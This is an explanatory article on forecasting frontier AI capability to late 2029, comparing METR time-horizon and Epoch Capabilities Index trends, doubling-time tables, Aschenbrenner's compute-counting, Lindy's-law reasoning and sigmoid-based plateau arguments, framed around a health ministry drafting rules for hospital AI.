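# Forecasting AI models three years ahead, and whether to assume that progress will plateau

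## What is being forecast, and how AI capability is measured

Forecasting AI capability means estimating what AI models will be able to do at a later date. Most forecasts extrapolate a measured trend past the last data point. Forecasters disagree about how long such a trend will hold. Some extend it unchanged, some expect a plateau, after which capability barely rises, and some expect progress to speed up. A fourth group thinks nobody should plan on a single path.

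A health ministry that starts writing rules for hospital AI software in December 2026 will need about three years for drafting, consultation and purchasing, so its rules will apply to the models of late 2029. The officials need to know whether the frontier models of 2029, meaning the most capable ones at that date, will be able to carry out a month-long audit of patient records alone or will still need someone to check each afternoon's work. The ministry can write rules for the software it already knows if progress stops, but if progress continues, those rules may be out of date on the day they take effect. Most measures of AI can't help the officials judge this, because they need a measure of capability that goes back several years and will still work in 2029.

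### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming problems or puzzles, with a fixed way of scoring them. Researchers run a model on the tasks and report the share it gets right. A benchmark can distinguish between models only if its tasks are neither far too hard nor far too easy for them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. The first GPT model and its successor, GPT-2, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was much better. Two much later OpenAI models, o1 and o3, would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

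A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their release. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra saturated two tests in 2026. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to OpenAI's launch table as reproduced by the software company Vellum. It also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

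Test designers can widen the band by varying the difficulty of the questions, but this makes the results noisier. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of similar difficulty measure precisely within a narrow range, while questions of very different difficulty cover a wide range with only a few at each level. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* describes a worse problem for three-year forecasts. Nobody can forecast a future model's score on a test hard enough to challenge it, because nobody has written that test yet. Two measures are meant to get around this problem by putting many tests of different difficulty on one scale.

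### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced a measure of AI capability based on this, called the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

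The procedure appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (For some tasks it has no reliable timings and uses estimates.) Then it gives each task to the model six times and fits a curve to the results. In symbols,

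p = sigmoid(β × (log h − log t))

where p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and turns zero into exactly one half. So when t equals h, the model succeeds half the time.

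Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.7, with logarithms to base 2 so that one unit means one doubling. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the model's chance of success is sigmoid(0.7 × 2), or about 80%. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, so the chance is about 20%. This model's 80% horizon, a measure METR also reports, is therefore about 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

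A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and the model usually needs much less time, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, and found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A task counts as long only if it can't be split into independent shorter tasks, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

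Most of METR's tasks are verifiable, meaning that a program can check the result. The human times are how long the tasks take someone new to the project. How well these results carry over to ordinary work is a separate dispute.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single score per model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method borrows from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who took different tests. For example, models A and B might both be tested on an easy benchmark, and B and C on a hard one. A and C have no benchmark in common, but B's results show roughly how much harder the second benchmark is. With enough overlaps, all the models and benchmarks can be placed on one scale.

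The formula, as Epoch AI gives it, is

score = sigmoid(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch's own illustration uses two tests that share a difficulty of 145.4. One is ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, with a slope of 0.21; the other is WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with a slope of 0.08. A model at 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML, so ARC-AGI separates close rivals well but saturates much sooner.

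This is the same curve as METR's, with C in place of log h and D in place of log t. But METR measures difficulty by human working time, which has a meaning outside AI, whereas Epoch infers it from the models' scores.

ECI values are meaningful mainly in comparison with one another. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on it. The fit uses no release dates or data on computing power, which is an advantage for forecasting because no trend over time is built into the model. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, found that capability rose roughly in a straight line over time.

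They also acknowledge that one number can't fully describe what a model can do. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of the index and 164 on the software version, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

### Straight lines, bends and the word plateau

METR usually draws its chart on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours are evenly spaced. A quantity grows exponentially if it always takes the same time to double. If a horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, then after T months it is h₀ × 2^(T/d), and its base-2 logarithm is log₂ h₀ + T/d. Plotted against T, this is a straight line with slope 1/d, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

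ECI scores use an ordinary scale, but a straight line on that chart means much the same thing. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so a steady gain in points per year corresponded to exponential growth in task length. Equal steps on either chart may still not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that no capability scale has truly equal intervals.

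A forecast can take several shapes. The table uses invented numbers for a quantity that starts at 1.

| Shape | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential, doubling every 6 months | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Slower exponential, doubling every 12 months | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Faster than exponential, each doubling 10% quicker than the last | 4.3 | 29 | 415 |
| Sigmoid with a ceiling of 20 | 3.5 | 9 | 15 |

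A sigmoid here is an S-shaped curve that starts out like an exponential and then levels off. Its inflection point, where it stops steepening and begins to flatten, comes at half the ceiling, which this example reaches after about 25 months. After one year the steady exponential, the accelerating curve and the sigmoid are all close to 4, and measurement error could easily hide the gaps between them. After three years they are at 64, 415 and 15 respectively. METR declines to fit a sigmoid to its own data because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because small changes in the data greatly change the estimated ceiling when only the left side of the curve is available.

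People mean different things when they say that AI has plateaued. Sometimes they mean that a test has saturated. Scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, for example, can hardly rise above 97.6%, so they will stay nearly flat however much later models improve. Sometimes they mean that growth has slowed but continues. For example, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

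A plateau in the strict sense is a lasting fall in capability growth to near zero. To identify one, a forecaster would need to see several generations of models fail to improve on tests where much higher scores were still possible. Only a plateau in this sense would let the ministry write its rules for the software of 2026. A slowdown would give the ministry more time, and a saturated test provides no evidence about capability in 2029.

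### Where the gains come from

Developers can improve a model by increasing training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it), by finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute (usually called algorithmic progress), or by gathering or generating more and better data. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, they have also relied heavily on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train these by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This works best where a computer can check the answer. Mathematics and coding have gained most from it, while skills such as choosing a research direction are much harder to train, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable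 Tasks* (2026). Both measures sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* estimates that the horizon went from doubling about every seven months to doubling about every 3.5 months. Much of the disagreement about 2029 is over whether these inputs can keep growing.

### The readings in late 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it set a record of 174 on the ECI. The previous high was GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to Bogaart and colleagues, though Lee had earlier put Astra at 166. Scores move a little like this because Epoch refits the whole index as results come in, and because it changed its statistical method in November. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains the change. The new version also estimates the probability that one model is more capable than another. It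 gives a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only 72% that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) identifies a technical choice in the handling of near-perfect results that affects the scores. A gap of two or three points between rivals shouldn't carry much weight, but the 24 points gained in the fifteen months between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 should.

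METR's readings show how the horizon grew and became harder to measure. Every row comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* except the last, which comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
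| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last interval is so wide because the suite had few tasks left that the model couldn't do. Of its 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. By May 2026, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

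*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, added much longer tasks. On this new suite, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon of frontier models doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. Most of the human times behind these figures are estimates, so the exact length of the horizon is less certain than its rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results and found the same pattern. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

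The two measures can be used to roughly check each other. Astra is 19 ECI points above GPT-5. At five points per doubling, that is 3.8 doublings, which would raise GPT-5's 3.6 hours to about 50 hours, close to a working week. The agreement is encouraging, but both measures rely heavily on tasks that a computer can score, so they could share a bias.

In December 2023, three years before the ministry began its draft, the newest version of GPT-4 had a time horizon of under four minutes, and a forty-hour week is more than 600 times as long.

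## The view that the trend will continue, and how to compute a three-year forecast

Some people expect AI capability to keep rising at its present rate because they think they know what drives the rise and that it will continue for years. Others make the more modest argument that nobody understands the process well enough to say when it will stop, so the best guess is that it will go on. Both groups use the same easy arithmetic, but the result depends mostly on a few choices they have to make first.

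### From a measured trend to a forecast

The forecaster starts by choosing a measure that is relevant to the question. This is difficult for a health ministry interested in auditing patient records, because Kinniment and colleagues chose METR's latest evaluations for their relevance to AI research and development, which is different work. The forecaster also has to use the same measure throughout. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3.6 hours, although GPT-5 hadn't improved. A forecaster who took an early reading from the old suite and a late one from the new suite would count that difference as progress.

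The next step is to choose which period to fit, which can change the forecast considerably. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI split its index's record at September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. The best models without reasoning had gained 6 points a year, and the best reasoning models have gained 14. Extending the older line would have given a forecast of about 146 for November 2026, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174.

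Epoch AI estimated the slope by drawing a straight line through the models that held the record when they came out, 13 of them in the reasoning era. Companies also release many small, cheap models, but including those would mix a trend in capability with a trend in prices. When the measure is a time horizon, the forecaster fits the line to the logarithms of the horizons.

A three-year forecast is the line's starting value plus three times its yearly increase. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models is at 168.8 on 3 December 2026. Three more years at 14 points a year would bring it to about 211, and three years at the older rate to about 187.

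A hospital can't interpret a score of 211, so the forecaster has to translate it into tasks. Epoch AI's curves for converting index scores into benchmark scores don't help this far out, because a model at 211 would get 99.5% on WeirdML and practically 100% on ARC-AGI. The time horizon is more useful. At roughly five points per doubling, a gain of 42 points is 8.4 doublings, which would multiply today's horizon by about 340. A gain of 18 points is 3.6 doublings, which would multiply it by about 12.

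This translation only works for tasks that models can already do to some extent. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is fairly reliable for those tasks but misleading for tasks that models can't do at all. One of Erdil's examples is a table of what AI could and couldn't do, published in 2016 by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. It omits programming, mathematics and answering questions, the abilities people cared about most by 2025. Erdil would estimate the difficulty of such tasks from what the human brain needs to learn them, about 10²⁴ operations over thirty years. Training runs for frontier models passed that number in about 2023. This is a very rough guide, but Erdil is surely right that people usually expect such abilities too late. If no model today can do some part of hospital work, a trend line fitted to other work can't predict when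 one will, and it may happen sooner than the line suggests.

The last step is to compute an interval around the forecast. Epoch AI refitted its line to 500 resampled versions of the scores and added the scatter of individual models around the line. For a record-setting model released on 3 December 2026, this gives a 90% interval of 165.2 to 175.0. The interval assumes that the trend holds, so it doesn't account for the possibility of another change like the one in September 2024. Epoch AI extends the line only to 1 January 2027.

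Cotra set an interval by judgement instead. In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and put the 20th percentile at 15 hours and the 80th at 40. The 80th percentile is therefore about 2.7 times the 20th for a one-year forecast. If the uncertainty is mainly about the trend's slope, it compounds, and the ratio grows to about 19 over three years.

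### Counting jumps

A cruder method, which needs no index, is to take two models released some years apart, judge how much better the later one is, and estimate when models will have improved by that much again. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, did this in June 2024 in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness*. The chapter compares GPT-2, a 2019 model that could string together a few plausible sentences, to a preschooler, and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-schooler. Aschenbrenner expected a second jump of that size by the end of 2027.

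Aschenbrenner got the date by estimating what had produced the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He counted orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. GPT-4's training took 3,000 to 10,000 times as many operations as GPT-2's, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude, and better methods had added another one or two. Compute and the gains from methods had each been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and he saw no reason for either to stop. For the four years after GPT-4, he projected an increase of three to six orders of magnitude in effective compute, with a best guess of about five, a factor of 100,000.

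That best guess of five orders of magnitude is a bit generous. Half an order a year from each of the two sources adds up to four orders in four years. The fifth would need a training cluster costing over $100 billion. Aschenbrenner called such a cluster plausible, and one costing tens of billions "very likely".

Aschenbrenner added a third source of gains, "unhobbling", which means removing obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has. On a set of METR's tasks, the basic version of GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time. The version that OpenAI released succeeded 20% of the time, and later training and better tools raised the same underlying model's success rate to nearly 40%. The most important obstacle was thinking time. GPT-4 could think coherently for a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), which Aschenbrenner equated with a few minutes of human work. A hundred thousand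 tokens would be equivalent to a working week, and millions to several months. With gains from all three sources, Aschenbrenner considered it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027.

Thirty months later, the essay's predictions about capability look good. OpenAI released its first reasoning models three months after the essay, and they performed better when given longer to reason, much as Aschenbrenner had hoped. Aschenbrenner also expected models to reach expert level within a generation or two on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions on which the best model then scored about 60% and experts about 80%. Models reached that level by the end of 2024.

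Time horizons give a rough check on the size of the second jump. Models of GPT-2's era could do tasks that take a person a couple of seconds, and GPT-4 reached 3.6 minutes in late 2023, an increase of about 100 times. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week is more than 600 times GPT-4's. Some of that increase was easy, though, because Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for models than two-minute tasks. Excluding the range from two to 30 minutes, the first jump was about 60-fold and the second has been about 80-fold. By this measure, the second jump has already happened, a year ahead of the deadline.

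The larger claim is still unresolved. As of December 2026, no company can give a model an AI researcher's entire job, but the forecast has a year left. The essay's political predictions are further from coming true. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Aschenbrenner expected the US government to absorb the leading labs into a national project by 2027 or 2028.

Situational Awareness also warned that the error bars were large and that a shortage of training data could stall progress. For a forecaster, a bigger weakness is its comparison of models with schoolchildren. One more jump beyond a smart high-schooler could mean almost anything, so the officials at the ministry couldn't say afterwards whether it had happened.

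### Projecting a capability index

Ho and colleagues scored models on an earlier version of the ECI, which had different units. On that version, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The highest score had been rising by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. At that rate, it would rise by 1.65 units in the three years from October 2025, about three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

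They admitted that this doesn't tell anyone which tasks the models of 2028 will do. So they compared their scores with METR's time horizons and fitted a conversion:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

where C is the model's score. For GPT-5 this gives 181 minutes, or three hours, which is close to METR's own estimates. For October 2028 they reported a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

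The weeks in this forecast are calendar weeks of continuous work, day and night. The lower end of the interval is a score of 2.65 + 3 × 0.45 = 4.00, which the formula converts to 440 hours, or 2.6 weeks of 168 hours each. The upper end also uses 168-hour weeks. Most readers will picture 17 weeks as about four months of somebody's job, but a working week is less than a quarter as long as a calendar week, so the figure represents more than four times that much work.

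| Score in October 2028 | Hours | 168-hour weeks | 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00, lower end of the interval | 440 | 2.6 | 11 |
| 4.30, GPT-5 plus 1.65 | 1,330 | 7.9 | 33 |
| 4.40, the score Ho and colleagues state | 1,920 | 11.4 | 48 |
| 4.51, the score that gives 17 weeks | 2,860 | 17 | 71 |
| 4.66, upper end of the interval | 5,020 | 30 | 125 |

The central figure has a second problem, since neither 4.30 nor 4.40 produces 17 weeks. One caption mentions a gain of 1.8 units, but that gives 4.45, which is still too low. Possibly the forecast started from a fitted line slightly above GPT-5. Even the small difference between 4.3 and 4.5 doubles the forecast. The conversion is also shaky this far beyond the data. It fits the available models fairly well (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit), but those models had horizons of a few hours at most, and the forecast applies it to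 more than a thousand hours.

Fourteen months into the projection, progress is ahead of it. Based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which have scores on both scales, one of Ho and colleagues' units is worth about 24 ECI points. That makes the slope they found about 13 points a year, with an interval of 11 to 16. The index rose about 15 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, using Astra's first score of 166. It rose about 19 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2, although Epoch AI's revisions in November account for some of that. Time horizons are also ahead of the projection. The formula gives 27 hours for a model released thirteen months after GPT-5, as Astra was, and Astra's horizon on METR's new suite is about a working week.

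The reason is probably in their own data. When they allowed the trend's slope to change once, it rose in April 2024 from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. They were cautious about this because the increase fell just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold, and because their method reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. Epoch AI's later data, which include another year of reasoning models, make the acceleration look real. If it is, the 0.55 is an average of a slow period and a fast one, and the interval around it reflects uncertainty about that average but not about which period the next three years will resemble. Their formula gives about 150 hours for October 2028 at the slow rate and about 6,200 at the fast rate.

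### Projecting doubling times

A forecaster can also extrapolate the horizon directly, without the index. If the horizon starts at one 40-hour work week, which is roughly Astra's horizon, and doubles every d months, it will be 2^(36/d) work weeks after 36 months.

The doubling time, d, depends heavily on which years a forecaster fits. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put it at about 210 days over the whole record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Ho and colleagues' formula implies about four months, and METR's November 2026 suite gave 3.6 months. In the table, a working year is 50 weeks.

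| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in 36 months | Horizon in late 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | the long-run record | 35 times | 35 weeks |
| 185 days | 2024 | 61 times | 1.2 working years |
| 135 days | 2025 | 280 times | 5.6 working years |
| 4 months | Ho and colleagues' formula | 512 times | 10 working years |
| 3.6 months | METR, November 2026 | 1,024 times | 20 working years |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 29, though every row starts from the same model on the same day. The choice of row affects the forecast far more than anything else in the calculation. ErnestScribbler calculated that today's horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the fastest rate. Counting the people who tried METR's tasks and failed would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, about half a doubling. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% would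 lower them by around two doublings, or seven months at the same rate.

Fithian's finding is a reason to doubt the fast slope, because progress would seem to speed up as models passed through the easy stretch between two and 30 minutes, even if they weren't improving much. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past that stretch in February 2025, with a horizon of one hour. Going from there to Astra's 40 hours took about 19 months and 5.3 doublings, which is again one doubling every 3.6 months. This figure is only approximate because it mixes two task suites. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, which nobody outside METR can test yet. If so, their times would be shorter than an ordinary professional's, the newest models' horizons would be underestimated, and the true growth would be even faster.

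The fast slope is therefore the better basis for forecasting the next year or so. It is less reliable for a three-year forecast because the rate has already changed once in the past three years, so a careful forecaster would show the seven-month row beside it.

The choice between the two slopes may matter less to the ministry than the table suggests. A month-long audit is about 170 hours of work. With a one-week horizon, and the steepness of 0.7 from the earlier example of METR's curve, a model completes a task of that length about 19% of the time. After three years, that rises to 89% if the horizon doubles every seven months, and to above 99% if it doubles every 3.6 months. On either slope, models can then usually do the audit, if it resembles the tasks METR uses. The success rate reaches 90% in mid-2028 on the fast slope and around the end of 2029 on the slow one. When rules take effect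 in late 2029, models would therefore have passed 90% more than a year earlier on the fast slope, but may not have reached it yet on the slow one.

### How long a trend can be expected to last

All these calculations assume that the trend's slope will stay the same for three years. Scott Alexander defended that as a starting assumption in May 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. Alexander grants that no exponential lasts forever, but we can't tell from this when one will end. United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters kept predicting the same for new solar power, but both trends continued.

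Alexander says it is best to understand the process behind a trend. An engineer who worked out that ramjets top out at about 3,500 km/h, for example, could have predicted where the airspeed record would stop. With AI, people know what data centres cost, but they don't really know why larger models keep getting better or how long researchers will keep finding new sources of data. When nobody understands the process, Alexander falls back on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a thing will last about as long again as it already has. By this rule, a geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago may well erupt within the hour, while one that has been quiet for 100,000 years almost certainly won't.

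The rule follows from one assumption, which is that the observer has turned up at a random moment in the trend's life. Suppose the trend is T years old and will last L years in all. The fraction already past, T/L, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least t more years if L is at least T + t, which means that T/L is at most T/(T + t). The probability of that is

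P(at least t more years) = T / (T + t)

This probability is one half when t equals T, so a trend's median remaining life equals its present age. The average is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. Alexander dates the era of scaling up models from 2019, so the trend is seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is 2/9 (22%), and within three years 3/10 (30%).

The weak point is T, because the rule gives no way to determine when the trend began. Aschenbrenner's figures for better methods go back to 2012, and a 14-year-old trend has only an 18% chance of ending within three years. But the fast slope behind the 1,024-fold forecast began with the reasoning models of September 2024, so it is two and a quarter years old and has a 3/5.25, or 57%, chance of ending within three years. The 30% figure is based on the last seven years, so it belongs with the slower, long-run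 slope and can't be combined with the slope from the last two years.

The formula gives the chance that a trend changes in any way, including by speeding up. The last change was an acceleration, when a 14-point trend in the ECI replaced a 6-point trend in September 2024. A slowdown to seven-month doublings would also count as a change. The 57% is the combined chance of all these outcomes, and the chance of a plateau is an unknown part of it.

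Alexander offers the rule only as a default for people who treat AI as a black box. Anyone with good evidence about chips, electricity or research methods should use that evidence instead. Even as a default, the rule gives little reason to expect that the models of 2029 will resemble those of 2026. By the short count, the fast trend has an even chance of lasting another 27 months. If the horizon stopped growing then, it would have increased about 180-fold, to more than three working years. The horizon would stay below one month of work only if it stopped growing within about seven and a half months. The short count gives less than a 22% chance of that, because the trend could also end by speeding up.

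## The view that a plateau is near

Anyone who forecasts a plateau by 2029 has to explain why AI would stop improving and why it would stop within three years rather than ten. Finding reasons for an eventual stop is easy, because nothing grows forever, but the date is much harder to justify, and most arguments for a plateau don't include one.

### Technologies and their limits

Most technologies improve slowly at first, then quickly while engineers fix the obvious faults, and then slowly again as the design approaches its physical limits. A graph of this progress over time is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. Progress speeds up again only if someone has a different method ready.

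The airspeed record, for example, took three or four generations of engine to set, according to Astral Codex Ten. Propeller planes got faster until they reached their limit, then turbojets did the same, and then ramjets, which stopped at about 3,500 km/h. Nobody built a successor to the ramjet, because no one wanted a faster aircraft enough to pay for it and get it past regulators. A forecaster who had extended the trend from the best years of the jet age would have predicted speeds that no plane ever reached.

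People who expect a plateau think each method of improving AI eventually reaches a limit. The first method was to train ever larger models on ever more text. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI has a panel of experts assess the field every five years, and its 2026 panel included Sara Hooker, Peter Norvig and Toby Walsh. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel credits this method with the main advances of the past five years, but finds that it is running short of good new data and that frontier models now cost too much to train. The panel expects the next gains to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. On the plateau view, the first method has reached its limit, and the newer methods already in use have limits too.

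*METR Time Horizons* gives a reason why reasoning models may soon improve more slowly. It estimates that time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and forecasts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. A developer that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can multiply that amount by 50 by reallocating its budget, but only once. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow no faster than total training compute. This is a good argument for a slowdown but doesn't imply a plateau, because at threefold growth a year the horizon would still be 27 times as long after three years. The slowdown hadn't arrived by November 2026, when the horizon on METR's newest suite was doubling every 3.6 months, or still growing tenfold a year.

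In the airspeed example, an engineer could calculate a top speed for ramjets, but nobody has calculated a comparable limit for reasoning models. In the Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander asks anyone who predicts a ceiling and claims to understand the process to show a model of it, including how fast data centres will grow and how fast methods will improve. Premature forecasts sometimes come true eventually. Alexander notes that South Korea's falling birth rate may finally have levelled off last year, after many United Nations forecasts that such declines were about to slow.

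AI developers have also changed their main method once already, in September 2024. Progress didn't flatten in between, and the ECI has risen more than twice as fast since. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the paper attributes to reasoning models. Several sigmoids in a row can therefore look like one long exponential, or even something faster, as long as each new method arrives in time.

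The leading AI models have become more alike, which is another possible sign of a maturing technology. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found the top four companies within 25 points of one another on the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by human votes. A 25-point lead means that people prefer the higher-ranked model about 54% of the time. But the same report found that frontier models had gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI. The companies have caught up with one another while all of them have kept improving, so the small gaps between them are not evidence for or against a plateau.

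### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani made the case to a major machine-learning conference that growth in time horizons was already slowing. Their paper, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, fitted a sigmoid to METR's own measurements and found an inflection point at 6 June 2025. If they were right, the horizon had been gaining fewer minutes each month for about eight months by the time they made their argument.

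They also built a second model to explain why this would happen. It treats capability as a product of two abilities:

capability = base ability × reasoning ability

Ge and colleagues fit separate curves over time to a model's base ability, which it gets from ordinary training, and its reasoning ability, which it adds by working through a problem at length. Of the three kinds of curve they tried, sigmoids matched the data best. They put the inflection point for base ability, where growth begins to slow, at 21 November 2024, two months after the first reasoning model. They put the one for reasoning ability at 6 June 2026, which was still in the future when they wrote. In this account, reasoning drove the large gains after growth in base ability began to slow. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off.

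Their theorem extends this to any number of technologies with evenly spaced inflection points. Capability rises steeply while some technologies are still early in their growth, but by the time the last one passes its inflection point, capability is within a factor of four of its final ceiling. This is because a sigmoid grows almost exponentially at first and adds very little later. Suppose two technologies each double every 12 months in their early phase. Their product doubles every six months at first, then every 12 months once one has levelled off, and stops growing when the other does too.

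Ge and colleagues conclude that progress will plateau unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning. They acknowledge that they built this idea into their model, but they leave it to others to judge how likely such a breakthrough is, which is the most important part of the forecast. On a logarithmic chart, a product of sigmoids can only get flatter over time, while the actual record got steeper in 2024. A model of this kind can match that record only if it adds a new technology partway through. Ge and colleagues therefore rely on a breakthrough to explain past progress but include no new one in their forecast.

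The simpler fit, with a single sigmoid, depends on Ge and colleagues' unusual choice to fit the horizons in raw minutes. METR fits its trend to their logarithms. Using raw minutes makes the newest models count for far more than the older ones. METR originally estimated a horizon of 5.4 minutes for the first GPT-4 and 138 minutes for GPT-5, so a curve that is ten times too high for GPT-4 is penalized about as much as one that is off by 35% for GPT-5. Models from before 2024 therefore hardly affect the curve, and the few most recent ones determine where it bends.

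Fithian's results suggest that the logarithm of minutes is a better scale than raw minutes, at least for horizons of this length. Apart from the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes, the difficulty of a task for AI models rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Fithian also does not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

Another weakness, which Ge and colleagues acknowledge, is that they judged their curves by how closely they matched the same data used to fit them. Curves with more adjustable parameters nearly always do better on such a test, and their two-part model had more than METR's exponential. A fair test required waiting for results from new models.

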